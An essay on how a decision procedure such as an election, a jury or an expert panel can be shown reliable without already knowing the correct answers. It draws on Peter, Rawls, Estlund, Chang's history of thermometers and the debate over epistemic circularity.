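# Judging a decision procedure's reliability without already knowing the correct answers

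## Why certifying a procedure seems to require the answers it is meant to supply

A decision procedure is a settled way of getting from a question to an answer that people will act on. Examples include elections, jury trials, expert panels, and newer arrangements in which AI systems debate a question or help a group agree on an answer. A procedure's *reliability* is how often it reaches the correct answer over a stated class of questions. Reliability is easy to measure when somebody can look up the answers. The philosophical problem arises when nobody can, or when people disagree about what the answers are. Much of the writing on this problem comes from the theory of democracy.

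Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, illustrates the difficulty with a town considering a new bridge. The decision depends only on whether the planned bridge would be stable, and the town engineer, who has the expertise to tell, concludes that it would. A vote on the bridge's stability would then be redundant, or "perhaps even crazy". Now suppose someone wanted to find out how good the townspeople are at judging bridges. The obvious method is to have them vote on several designs and compare their votes with the engineer's verdicts. But anyone who can do that could rely on the engineer's verdicts instead of a vote.

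### What there is to be right about

Whether the planned bridge is stable doesn't depend on what the town decides. A standard like this is *procedure-independent*, meaning that it determines whether an outcome is correct regardless of how the outcome was produced. Only some procedures have such a standard for their outcomes. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedure and gives an example of each.

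A group wants to divide a cake equally, so one man cuts it and takes the last piece. He will cut equal slices, because that way he gets the largest slice he can. Anyone could state the standard before the cutting starts, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it rare in cases of much practical interest. A criminal trial has an equally clear standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no workable set of rules guarantees that result, and a court that follows the law carefully can still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. If people gamble voluntarily at fair odds and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of cash is fair whatever it happens to be. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, in which there is no independent criterion for the right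 result.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, groups the cake and the trial together as "impure" cases. The question of reliability arises for both because each can produce a wrong result. A series of fair bets has no separate correct distribution to reach, so one can only ask whether the bets were fair and whether the players really made them. With the cake, the possibility of error hardly matters because anyone can check the division by weighing the slices. The trial is more troublesome because the standard for a correct verdict is clear but it is hard to tell whether a verdict meets it, and a court that had a separate way of knowing who committed the crime would not need a trial to find out.

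One could treat democracy like the gamble and hold that its decisions, whatever they are, bind people because the procedure respects their equality. Peter calls such views "deep proceduralist", a label borrowed from the political philosopher David Estlund. They avoid the worry, but a coin flip is fair too, and Estlund argued in 1997 that a fair method may not be good enough if it is too unlikely to produce the just outcome. Anyone who wants democracy to do better than a coin flip has to claim that it has some tendency to get things right. Philosophers who make this claim are called epistemic democrats ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge), and they need to explain how anyone could know that it is true.

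### The argument in steps

An *answer key* here means knowledge of the correct answers to some questions, obtained without using the procedure under test.

1. Trusting a procedure requires evidence that it tends to be right.
2. Getting such evidence requires comparing the procedure's outputs with the correct answers.
3. Making that comparison requires an answer key.
4. Anyone who has an answer key does not need the procedure.

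If all four steps hold, the only people who can certify a procedure are the people who have no use for it.

The legal theorist Hans Kelsen made an early version of the point in 1955. He was attacking the doctrine that democracy presupposes an objective common good which people can know and can therefore will. Of that doctrine he wrote: "If it were correct, democracy would not be possible." The remark is terse, and *Relativism and Leadership in Hans Kelsen's Theory of Democracy* (2026) fills in the reasoning behind it. Kelsen held that value judgements are valid only relative to the person who makes them, and that if a common interest exists at all, nobody can know what it is. He thought Plato was at least consistent: if some people do know the absolute good, they should rule and the others should obey, and majority rule looks irrational. His own defence of majority rule made no appeal to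 correct decisions. Under it, the people who approve of the laws always outnumber those who disapprove and remain bound by them, which is as near as a society can come to everyone's being free. (The same 1955 article describes the link between relativism and democracy as one of "congeniality", not logical necessity, which sits a little awkwardly with "would not be possible".)

Peter keeps the structure of Kelsen's challenge but drops the relativism. Her *authority dilemma* arises when the facts give some person or small group a right to tell others what to believe about the correct decision. Either the town follows those people, and the decision is not democratic, or it insists on a democratic decision and has to defend that choice on grounds other than knowledge. She first criticizes the view that a political decision is legitimate if and only if it is correct. Applying that view requires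 someone who can identify the correct decisions, and if there is such a person, the vote is redundant.

Estlund's position, *epistemic proceduralism*, seems to handle this dilemma better. He holds that democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to decide well, even when a particular decision is wrong. Among procedures that beat random choice, democracy must be the best, or close to the best, at finding correct answers, and it must be so in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. Peter calls this "a step in the right direction" but argues that it faces the same dilemma. If general acceptance is what *makes* a procedure the best, there is no independent truth for it to track. If a procedure is best because it tracks the truth, somebody must have the authority to say which outcomes are correct and which procedure comes closest to them.

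In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon focuses on the epistemic part of this problem. An epistemic defence of democracy has to show that democratic procedures tend to yield correct decisions, but reasonable people persistently disagree about which decisions are correct. The challenge, as Hannon states it, is to show that the procedures are reliable without assuming anything controversial about which outcomes are right. Hannon quotes the political theorist Sean Ingham, who thinks no convincing argument could do this, but Hannon thinks the challenge can be answered. Gaus, in *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, presses Estlund on the same point and asks what test would show that democracy is the best procedure.

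Peter's dilemma assumes that somebody has the answers. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, considers the more usual situation in which nobody does, and finds a circle. To know that a decision was correct, one must know that the election behind it was reliable, but to check that the election was reliable, one must know that the decision was correct. Williams adds that this is as much a problem for people who would give power to experts as it is for democrats. That seems right. In the bridge example, Peter stipulates that the engineer has the expertise, but a real town would have to find out whether the engineer had it.

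### Where the argument can fail

The council cannot follow the engineer's calculations, but it can learn that her training covered the relevant physics and check whether the bridges she approved over the past twenty years are still standing. If they are, the council has good reason to trust her about the new bridge, even though it could not tell without her whether that bridge is stable. So evidence that a source is reliable need not make the source redundant, and Peter's reply to Estlund seems to move too quickly here. Someone can know which procedure is usually right without knowing what is right in the case at hand. The engineer's training and her old bridges correspond to two different gaps in the numbered argument.

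Her training bears on step 2, the claim that evidence of reliability can come only from comparing outputs with correct answers. Rawls's cake is a clear counterexample. He never weighs the slices, but infers that they will be equal because the cutter chooses last and wants a large piece. This is a *structural argument*, one that starts from the features of a procedure, and Estlund offers such an argument for democratic deliberation. Its conclusion is only as good as its assumptions, and Rawls is open about his: the cutter must be able to cut evenly and must want as much cake as he can get. Williams objects that structural arguments in politics are conditional in the same way. They show that elections are reliable *if* enough voters are competent, sincere and independent, and he doubts that anyone can establish this condition precisely enough without already knowing which decisions were correct.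 Finding out whether a cutter likes cake is much easier than finding out whether several million voters, some of them misled by a dishonest campaign, were competent enough on a given day. Step 2 is therefore false as a general claim, but a structural argument helps certify a particular procedure only if somebody can check its conditions separately from the results.

The old bridges are relevant to step 4. The phrase "an answer key" changes meaning between the last two steps. Testing a procedure requires correct answers to some questions, while doing without it requires correct answers to every question one wants to ask. Answers can also arrive too late to replace the procedure. Anyone can check a weather forecast by looking outside the next day, but the forecast is still useful beforehand.

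Knowing the answers to some questions can be enough to estimate a procedure's reliability on others. Suppose an examiner has the correct answers to 100 questions and puts them to a panel, which gets 80 right. If the 100 questions are a random sample from some larger class, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval puts the panel's reliability over the whole class at roughly 71 to 87 per cent. The examiner already had the answers to the 100 questions, so the panel is useful only for the others in the class. With a longer test, the range would be narrower, at about 76 to 84 per cent for 320 right out of 400.

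All this applies only to questions of the same kind as those in the test. Suppose that half of the questions the panel will face resemble the 100, that it scores exactly 80 per cent on that half, and that the other half are contested questions for which the examiner has no key. The panel's overall reliability could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if it gets every contested question wrong, to 90 per cent, if it gets them all right. Testing it on ten thousand more questions like the 100 would not narrow that range. There is some reason to expect the panel's accuracy to differ between the two halves, because questions with agreed answers are often easier.

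*Extrapolation* means inferring how reliable a procedure is on questions without known answers from how it does on questions with them. Estlund relies on it when he proposes to judge democracies by whether they avoid what everyone agrees are disasters. Hannon accepts that critics can challenge this inference, but he argues that the challenge calls for caution about particular extrapolations and does not make epistemic democracy incoherent. That is a fair reply to the charge that the project undermines itself, though each extrapolation must still be defended on its own evidence.

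### One decision, and other people

Even good evidence that a panel is right 80 per cent of the time does not show which fifth of its decisions are wrong. A losing voter can consistently believe that elections usually decide well and that this one decided badly, just as a lawyer can respect the courts and still think her client innocent. Nor does one proven miscarriage of justice show that trials are unreliable. Richard Rorty conflated the reliability of a procedure with the ability to recognise when it is right. He argued that nobody can aim at something without being able to recognise it on getting it, and that truth is therefore irrelevant to democratic politics. Hannon replies that a procedure can aim at the truth even if nobody can tell, in a given case, whether it has reached it.

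Peter's own response to the dilemma is to give up the appeal to reliability. She considers a dispute over whether a new minimum wage would significantly raise unemployment, in which the experts disagree, neither side can show that the other has made a mistake, and each regards the other as equally likely to be right. She argues that each side then has reason to move some way towards the other, even if doing so makes nobody's belief more accurate. In her view, democratic deliberation belongs where nobody has the engineer's kind of authority. This may well be a good reason to deliberate, but it gives no evidence of how often deliberators will end up with the correct policy.

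Certifying a procedure may also require convincing people who disagree about the correct answers. Suppose one citizen thinks that eight of ten past referendums came out right. Another disagrees with her about six of those eight and about nothing else, and so counts two. Each may be satisfied with her own score, but neither can use it to persuade the other, because each scored the procedure against what she takes to be the correct answers. Estlund raised this difficulty in 1993 when discussing whether the average voter does better than a coin flip. Even if voters do, he argued, it seems "impossible to establish publicly" without independent access to the truth.

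A person deciding privately whether to trust a procedure may need only her own answer key, provided that she did not get it by deferring to the procedure. A government also needs to justify the procedure's reliability in public. Williams points out that many sincere people will be reluctant to vote and deliberate carefully if they think the system performs badly anyway, so a failure to justify its reliability publicly could make it less reliable. A public test needs a key that both citizens accept, even if it is much shorter than the one either would have written alone. In the referendum example, they agree about four results out of ten, two right and two wrong.

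## Thermometers tested before anyone knew a true temperature

The two citizens who disagree about past referendums at least agree about four results out of ten. Eighteenth-century physicists who wanted to test a thermometer had no list of true temperatures to check its readings against, because apart from touch, thermometers were their only way to tell how hot something was. Yet by the 1840s physicists had good reasons to trust some thermometers more than others. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains how this happened in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

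### From touch to steam

People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that fluids expand as they come to feel hotter, so they enclosed a fluid in a tube and watched its level. This device, a thermoscope, shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers. People had reason to trust it only because it mostly agreed with touch, yet it could also correct touch. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the bowl. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, mentions caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter but feel colder. Under Chang's "principle of respect", a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to be credible, but it can correct the old one in particular cases.

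Putting numbers on a thermoscope requires *fixed points*, phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on Chang's book, lists some early proposals. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood, Joachim Dalencé used freezing water and melting butter, and John Fowler used the hottest water in which a person could bear to keep a hand still. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, which seems a better fixed point than any of those early proposals.

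Air pressure caused part of the variation, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. The rest was harder to deal with. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, had found that water warmed by more than a degree between its first bubbles and a full boil. He thought dissolved air was producing bubbles before the water truly boiled, so he spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The airless water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported in 1812 that the vessel also affected the boiling point, with water boiling at 101.232°C in glass and 100.000°C in metal. In 1869, Georg Krebs heated liquid water to 200°C.

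Even a thermometer whose scale depends on the boiling point can show that two pots of water boil at different temperatures. Its readings don't have to be right, as long as it always gives the same reading at the same temperature. If a maker sets the 100 mark in a metal pot and the mercury later climbs past that mark in a glass one, the two pots are boiling at different temperatures, whatever their true temperatures are.

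Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam above the water instead. De Luc doubted that this would help, since the steam and water mix before the steam escapes and must affect each other's temperature. In 1842, however, François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Scientists had thus used thermometers with a poor fixed point to find a better one. John Aitken showed in 1880–81 that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without condensing. The steam point had therefore been reliable partly by luck, because air is almost always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it.

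### Regnault's test

Thermometers that agree at the fixed points can still disagree in between. Suppose a maker fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks 0 and 100 on each, and divides the space between evenly. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26, according to figures from Chang reproduced by NYU. At most one of them can be right. To choose, a physicist would have to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and finding that out would require a thermometer he already trusted. Chang calls this the "problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means relating to laws). We use a law to infer a quantity X that we cannot observe from a quantity Y that we can, but testing the law would require separate knowledge of X.

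De Luc tried to produce a known temperature by mixing equal amounts of water at the melting and boiling points, which he reasoned should end up halfway between. His scale put boiling at 80, so the mixture should have read 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury "for making thermometers". But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Nobody could settle this disagreement by measurement without a trustworthy thermometer.

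Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published his results in 1847, tested thermometers for comparability, a weaker requirement than accuracy. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another in the same conditions. He tested this by varying a feature of the instrument that ought not to matter, such as the glass in mercury thermometers. The table gives his readings for two kinds of glass, in degrees Celsius.

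| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The last column is the evidence against mercury. Two mercury thermometers that agreed at 100 degrees differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range, so they could not both be right. The air readings only label the rows, and the argument would hold even if they were all wrong.

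An air thermometer infers temperature from the pressure or volume of enclosed air. Regnault compared two that held air at different densities. At 0°C, the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and about 583 in the other. Both read 95.57 degrees at the first comparison, and they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees up to about 340. Not all gas thermometers agreed this closely. When he compared air with another gas, which the slides call sulfuric acid, the readings matched at about 98 degrees but differed by 2.95 at about 320.

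The test assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it, but it is a much weaker assumption than De Luc's calculation required. Regnault's apparatus still had some suspect parts, since he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held little air, mercury thermometers were not far off at the temperatures involved, and the question was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had arrived at them.

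The test was not guaranteed to single out one type of thermometer. Every type might have failed, or several might have passed but disagreed with each other.

### Three responses to the circle

The philosopher of science Julian Reiss stated the general problem in 2008, in a passage that Williams quotes. To know the value of a variable, we need to know that our way of measuring it gives correct results, but to check that, we need to know the value. Without independent access to either, it seems we can never know either. Following Catherine Elgin, Reiss distinguishes three responses, which he calls arbitrary, absolute and equilibrium.

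The arbitrary response is to define temperature as whatever a certain thermometer reads. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended an extreme version of this view in 1927, holding that different measuring operations, strictly speaking, measure different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists "automatic reliability" among the problems with it. If an instrument is correct by definition, it cannot be wrong, so Regnault's two mercury thermometers would have been measuring two different quantities, each perfectly. This makes it hard to explain why scientists regularly replace instruments with more accurate ones for empirical reasons.

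On the absolute response, scientists know the true value at certain fixed points, check the instrument there, and infer that it is accurate in general. The history of boiling shows that the points may not be fixed. Williams attributes this difficulty to impurities in the water, but De Luc's water overheated because he had purified it of air. The inference also fails, because the water thermometer that is correct at 0 and 100 reads 26 where mercury reads 50.

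Reiss and Chang prefer the equilibrium response, in which scientists treat both the instrument and the values as fallible and use each to correct the other. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration* and compares it to looking at his scratched glasses through those same glasses, which are good enough to show him the scratches. A problem Fahrenheit faced shows how repeated correction can work. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of liquids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, he would have had to start with the vessel at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, resetting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating. Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 60°C and the vessel makes up a tenth of the total heat capacity. With the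 vessel at 50°C, the mixture comes to 59°C. Resetting the vessel to 59°C gives 59.9°C, and the next round gives 59.99°C, so the measurements approach 60°C without the experimenter needing to know that value in advance.

In that example the error is sure to shrink, because nine tenths of each result comes from the liquids. Scientific inquiry in general offers no such guarantee. The case for the equilibrium response is that it fits what thermometer makers did and allows for the discovery that either the instrument or the supposed fixed point was wrong. Reiss adds that once a thermometer does what its users want, there is no point in asking whether it gives the *true* temperature. Chang denies that we can assess progress as closeness to the truth, since nobody can check how close we are. He would assess it by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Accuracy raises the same problem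 if it means closeness to the true value, but people can check whether instruments agree.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

If mutual support is good enough for thermometers, almost any source might seem to qualify. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case in 2000 that seems clearly unacceptable. Roxanne's only information about how much fuel is in her car comes from its fuel gauge. Barnett (2013) follows her for ten days in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, so she believes the tank is a quarter full and again notes that the gauge was right. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record by her notes, and she concludes that it is reliable.

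Her gauge works, but she would also have recorded ten successes if the needle had been stuck on "full" all along. Since her method produces a perfect record whether or not the gauge works, the record should not change her confidence in it. If she began by thinking there was an even chance that it worked, she should still think so.

Regnault also had only thermometers to test thermometers with. But he compared one reading with another without assuming that either was true, so a thermometer could fail the test, as mercury thermometers did. Roxanne uses each reading twice, as the gauge's answer and as the correct answer used to check it. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, points out that ordinary drivers have other checks. The needle should fall as they drive and return to "full" when they fill the tank, and a stuck needle would fail those checks.

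William Alston called the fault in arguments like Roxanne's *epistemic circularity*. An epistemically circular argument defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. It isn't logically circular, because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. Alston's main example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, is sense perception. One could collect a sample of beliefs based on the senses and count how many are true, but the only way to check them is to use the senses again. He thought memory, introspection and reasoning had the same problem.

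Alston accepted that such arguments can justify their conclusions. On a reliabilist theory, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. If perception is in fact reliable, the premises about particular perceptions are justified, and so is the conclusion that perception is reliable. But the same is true of crystal balls. If gazing into them is reliable, its record can show that it is. Alston called this result "a stone instead of bread" because it doesn't help someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

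Philosophers disagree about whether any circular support is acceptable. Vogel and Richard Fumerton object to reliabilism because it would let Roxanne learn that her gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen objects more broadly that theories on which a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. But if we had to know that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, we would need another source to check it, and another to check that one, until we ran out of sources or came back to one we had already used. James Van Cleve has argued that we may have to accept some circular support if the alternative is scepticism. Bondy replies that circular support is always illegitimate, because tea-leaf readers can produce circular arguments too. Barnett thinks Roxanne made her mistake on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full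 without any reason to trust the gauge.

Certifying a decision procedure does not require settling this dispute. Nobody can check perception, memory and reasoning all at once without relying on them, but people can check a fuel gauge or an election by independent means. Even if a circular argument could justify belief in private, it could not serve as public evidence, because a person who doubts elections will also doubt any premise that rests on their results. A useful test is one that an unreliable procedure would probably fail. Coherence among beliefs is not enough for this. Roxanne's beliefs about her gauge and her tank cohere perfectly, and Van Cleve has pointed out that theories which base knowledge on coherence let her reach her conclusion by the same steps. The thermometer makers, by contrast, kept getting results that did not fit and had to change something.

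### Errors that all the instruments share

Regnault's comparison could reveal errors that varied from one instrument to another, but not an error common to all of them. If air expanded in such a way that every air thermometer read 203 when the true temperature was 200, the instruments would agree and pass the test. As Granados Mateo says, Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, which is less than showing that it was correct.

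Comparing instruments that work in different ways provides a further test. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, in which the electric current across a junction of two metals indicates the temperature. It gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that, as NYU reports. Over the range he studied, the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the thermocouple's current all seemed to change in proportion to one another. It would be something of a coincidence if three different effects were all distorted in the same way.

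Isaac thinks that agreement of this kind is evidence about the world, and that Chang gives up too much by setting truth aside. His example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of small particles suspended in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops, where the jittering was only a source of noise. Isaac thinks their agreement supports the value, which neither method assumed, but doesn't support in the same way the claim that matter consists of particles, which both methods assumed from the start.

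A consistent instrument may also measure something other than what its users intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about psychological questionnaires. Even if a test of English comprehension gives repeatable scores that fit a statistical model well, psychologists still have to find out whether the scores reflect comprehension.

### Democracy in the same circle

Williams finds a circle between elections and their decisions. This is Reiss's problem, with elections in place of thermometers and just decisions in place of temperatures. The arbitrary response here is to hold that whatever the voters choose is correct because they chose it. Williams treats Estlund's structural argument as related to that view but more plausible, and the appeal to agreed disasters as a version of the fixed-point response. He rejects both. He prefers mutual revision, in which people use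 expert research on the process and on its decisions to adjust their judgements of both.

In his hypothetical example, people judge that the last election was reliable and that a recent war was justified. Later research shows that the earlier reports about the war left out important facts, and people come to see the war as a disaster. They can then reconsider the war or lower their opinion of the election. They keep revising their judgements until they fit together, and start again when new research arrives.

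Williams admits that this is much harder than improving a thermometer, because there are more variables, many of the judgements involve values, and the experts may be biased or the public may think they are. He also borrows from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who calls knowledge "interactive" when it changes the thing it describes. Low public confidence can make elections less reliable, whereas a thermometer gives the same reading whatever people think of it. The question of true reliability therefore still matters in politics, even though Reiss thought it would become idle for a good thermometer.

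Regnault could expose two thermometers to the same heat, see that they disagreed, and repeat the test the next day, but nobody can rerun a national election under the same conditions. And when people's opinion of the war conflicts with their opinion of the election, they can change whichever opinion they like less. A supporter of the government can keep approving of both the war and the election by finding fault with the new research each time. The resulting beliefs will be coherent, but no finding could have upset them. For mutual revision to be more like Regnault's test than Roxanne's, people would need to say beforehand which findings about the war would lower their opinion of the election.

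## Estlund's structural argument for democratic deliberation

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund tries to show that a democracy could have some tendency to reach just decisions, without first saying which decisions are just. He argues from how citizens make decisions, much as Rawls predicts equal slices of cake from the rule that the cutter chooses last. It is harder to predict what citizens will decide about a tax or a war than how someone will cut a cake, so Estlund keeps his claim as weak as he can.

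### How little he has to show

On page 168 he lists what he needs. Some democratic arrangement must do better than a random choice among the options presented, and it must not do too much worse than any nondemocratic arrangement. Both claims, and the arguments for them, must also be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't claim that democracy usually gets the right answer, and he grants that the ignorant may often outvote the enlightened few. On a question with four options, a random device picks the right one 25 per cent of the time, so a procedure that was right 30 per cent of the time would pass if every question mattered equally. (Some matter far more than others, so Estlund weights decisions by their importance.)

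Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the example of a jury trial to answer the objection that this standard is too low to give laws any authority. After a proper trial and a conviction, the jailer has a duty not to free the prisoner, even if the jury was wrong. He would seem to have no such duty if the court had picked its verdict at random. So because trials tend to reach correct verdicts, even their mistaken verdicts have authority, within limits, and epistemic proceduralism treats democratic laws the same way. On page 158 of the book, Estlund goes further and says he thinks people would have to comply with the verdicts of the best available trial system even if it were only moderately reliable.

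Estlund doesn't count the points of view of crazy or vicious people as qualified, for instance those who think their own race should rule the others. But a view can be false and still be qualified. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will directly, a government may not coerce atheists on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best what to do therefore has the right to rule.

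The acceptability requirement rules out the most obvious evidence, a record of just decisions. Suppose a defender of democracy argues that democracies tend to adopt progressive income taxes, that such taxes are just, and therefore that democracies tend to decide justly. A reasonable supporter of a flat tax would reject the second premise and count the same record against democracy. Estlund therefore wants an argument that leaves open what justice requires. A weak conclusion also helps, because it gives people less to dispute.

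### Exams, experiments and unknown answers

Estlund describes *substantive* accounts as ones that start from a view of what the right answers are (p. 169). For example, if we know that a zoology test will be about fish, and that Bill is an expert on fish, we can predict that Bill will do well. A substantive defence of democracy might assume that Rawls's principles of justice are correct and argue that democracies tend to follow them. Other predictions don't depend on the content of the test. Students who cooperate will probably do better than any of them would alone, students who studied will tend to beat those who didn't, and the person who wrote the test would probably do very well. A *formal* account of democracy makes this kind of prediction about justice, without assuming what justice requires. Structural arguments are formal in this sense, though Estlund also uses "formal" for arguments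 that infer good performance in general from good performance on agreed disasters.

The exam predictions are convincing partly because teachers have marked many exams and found that students who studied usually scored higher. The prediction about cooperating students doesn't require the answer key to the coming test, but it relies on experience with the keys to earlier ones. The person who wrote the test is a different case because she decided which answers would count as correct. Nobody can do the same for justice if, as Estlund assumes, its standards don't depend on what voters or rulers decide. This leaves open what would take the place of the marked exams when the subject is justice.

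Estlund answers people who find formal arguments far-fetched by arguing that science depends on them. Investigators often have no independent way to check a method's results against the truth, so they argue that the method would tend to find the truth, whatever it is. In a randomized drug trial, for example, assigning patients by lot makes the two groups similar on average, and a researcher can see why that helps without knowing whether the drug works. Ingham (2013) makes the same comparison in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, arguing that a good justification of a research design does not presuppose the hypothesis that the research will test.

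Estlund considers the objection that scientists check experiments against other experiments and against what they can see (p. 170). He responds by asking why anyone should trust those checks. If the answer is that further checks support them, the same question applies to those. Even when observation confirms a theory's predictions, scientists also accept other parts of the theory that nobody has observed. He concludes that the formal method is "familiar and above reproach".

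Estlund is right that no inquiry can check all its methods against independently known answers. But that doesn't make the case for deliberation as good as the case for a typical scientific method. Regnault checked thermometers against other thermometers, yet any type he tested could have failed, and mercury thermometers did. An argument for deliberation deserves similar trust only if someone can say what result would have counted against it.

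### The model deliberation

Some philosophers have hoped to base a structural argument on contractualism, the theory that just rules are roughly those nobody could reasonably reject in an ideal negotiation. If democratic politics resembles that negotiation, its laws should tend to be just. Estlund rejects this argument, mainly because every party to the ideal negotiation has a veto (page 243). In a country of millions, a veto would let one misinformed person block a good law. Without vetoes, a well-fed majority pressing only its own reasonable claims could outvote a starving minority. Voters therefore have to consider what is just, not only what they can reasonably demand for themselves.

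Estlund imagines what he calls the *model deliberation*, a discussion in which people address that question directly. Its conclusions don't define justice, and the participants can get it wrong. On pages 175 and 176, he requires that everyone have full and equal access to the discussion and sets eight more specific conditions. The table lists these, and its right-hand column adds what an observer might check in a real meeting without knowing which decision was right.

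| Condition | What an observer could check |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same chance to speak | Who gets the floor, and what keeps others from it |
| People speak only to help others appreciate reasons | Very little, since this depends on motives |
| Everyone with interests at stake is present or has an effective spokesperson | Who attends, given some agreement about whose interests count |
| Everyone can speak for as long as they wish | The rules and the clock |
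| Everyone has equal bargaining power | Threats, favours, and who depends on whom |
| Everyone gives equal credit and attention to everyone else | Whether the same remark gets the same hearing from different speakers |
| Everyone tends to recognise a good reason when they see one | Unclear |
| Participants take seriously even views that none of them holds | Whether anyone puts the opposing case |

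Estlund chose the conditions on this list by asking which ones would make it plausible that people deliberating under them would tend to reach morally right decisions, not by studying successful meetings. That makes his claim about the model hard to deny, but it also means we can infer little from it about any actual parliament. He points out that studies of biased discussions can't refute the claim, because no real discussion meets all the conditions. For the same reason, a successful real discussion can't confirm it.

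The model is supposed to work mainly by pooling reasons. A few people with limited time will notice only some of the considerations that bear on a political question, and more people will usually notice more. Estlund takes part of this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets use knowledge scattered among many people that no central planner could collect. But Estlund wants citizens to be like scientists, who can correct one another because they all ask which theory is true, rather than like entrepreneurs, who each ask what will maximize their own profits. Citizens would all ask what the community ought to do.

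The standard doubt, which comes partly from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that people tend to take less care over decisions whose bad effects fall on others. Estlund answers on page 178 that citizens needn't care about justice as much as they care about their own money, as long as they care enough to think about it. He is also unimpressed by surveys showing how little voters know. He says that parents do badly on questionnaires about raising healthy and educated children, yet it is not absurd to think that many of them make good decisions anyway.

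Estlund's mechanism supports wide discussion more directly than it supports universal suffrage. If the benefit comes from pooling reasons, all citizens could join the discussion and a small random group could then decide. Estlund raises this possibility on page 182 and says he sees nothing particularly offensive in it if it had practical advantages.

### The blind men and the elephant

Estlund illustrates pooling with the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Suppose that what each man feels fits four animals equally well, one of which is an elephant. Each thinks the chance that it is an elephant is one in four, so they all vote no and are wrong. Learning only how the others voted would make them more confident, since everyone else said no too. But if they describe to each other what they feel, they may discover that an elephant is the only animal that fits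 all the descriptions.

On pages 231 to 234, Estlund uses the story to separate his argument from the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes that involves no discussion. The theorem assumes that each voter is somewhat reliable, but the blind men are unreliable until they talk to each other. It also helps Estlund's argument that the story doesn't depend on the animal. Men who had touched a hippopotamus could identify it by the same method.

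But the story assumes that the men report honestly and accurately, and that they know enough about animals to tell which one fits. If somebody had paid one of them to report horns, or if they all believed that elephants have scales, talking could make them confident in the wrong answer. Pooling information may also fail to settle political disagreements, because two citizens can accept all the same facts about a tax and still disagree about whether it is just. Estlund acknowledges that discussion can go wrong through groupthink and polarization, and he says on page 234 that he has no detailed account of when reasoning together helps.

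### Why real politics should not copy the model

In chapter 10, Estlund rejects the mirroring doctrine for most of public life. This is the view that politics should resemble the model deliberation as closely as possible, which might seem to follow from how well the model would work. His examples include Kurt, who has the money to run a small publishing house and prints his friends' poetry, and Francis, whose films change the views of millions without containing any arguments. The rules of the model would exclude both, since Kurt's friends have unequal access to an audience and Francis doesn't give reasons. A society that followed those rules everywhere would lose a great deal of valuable work.

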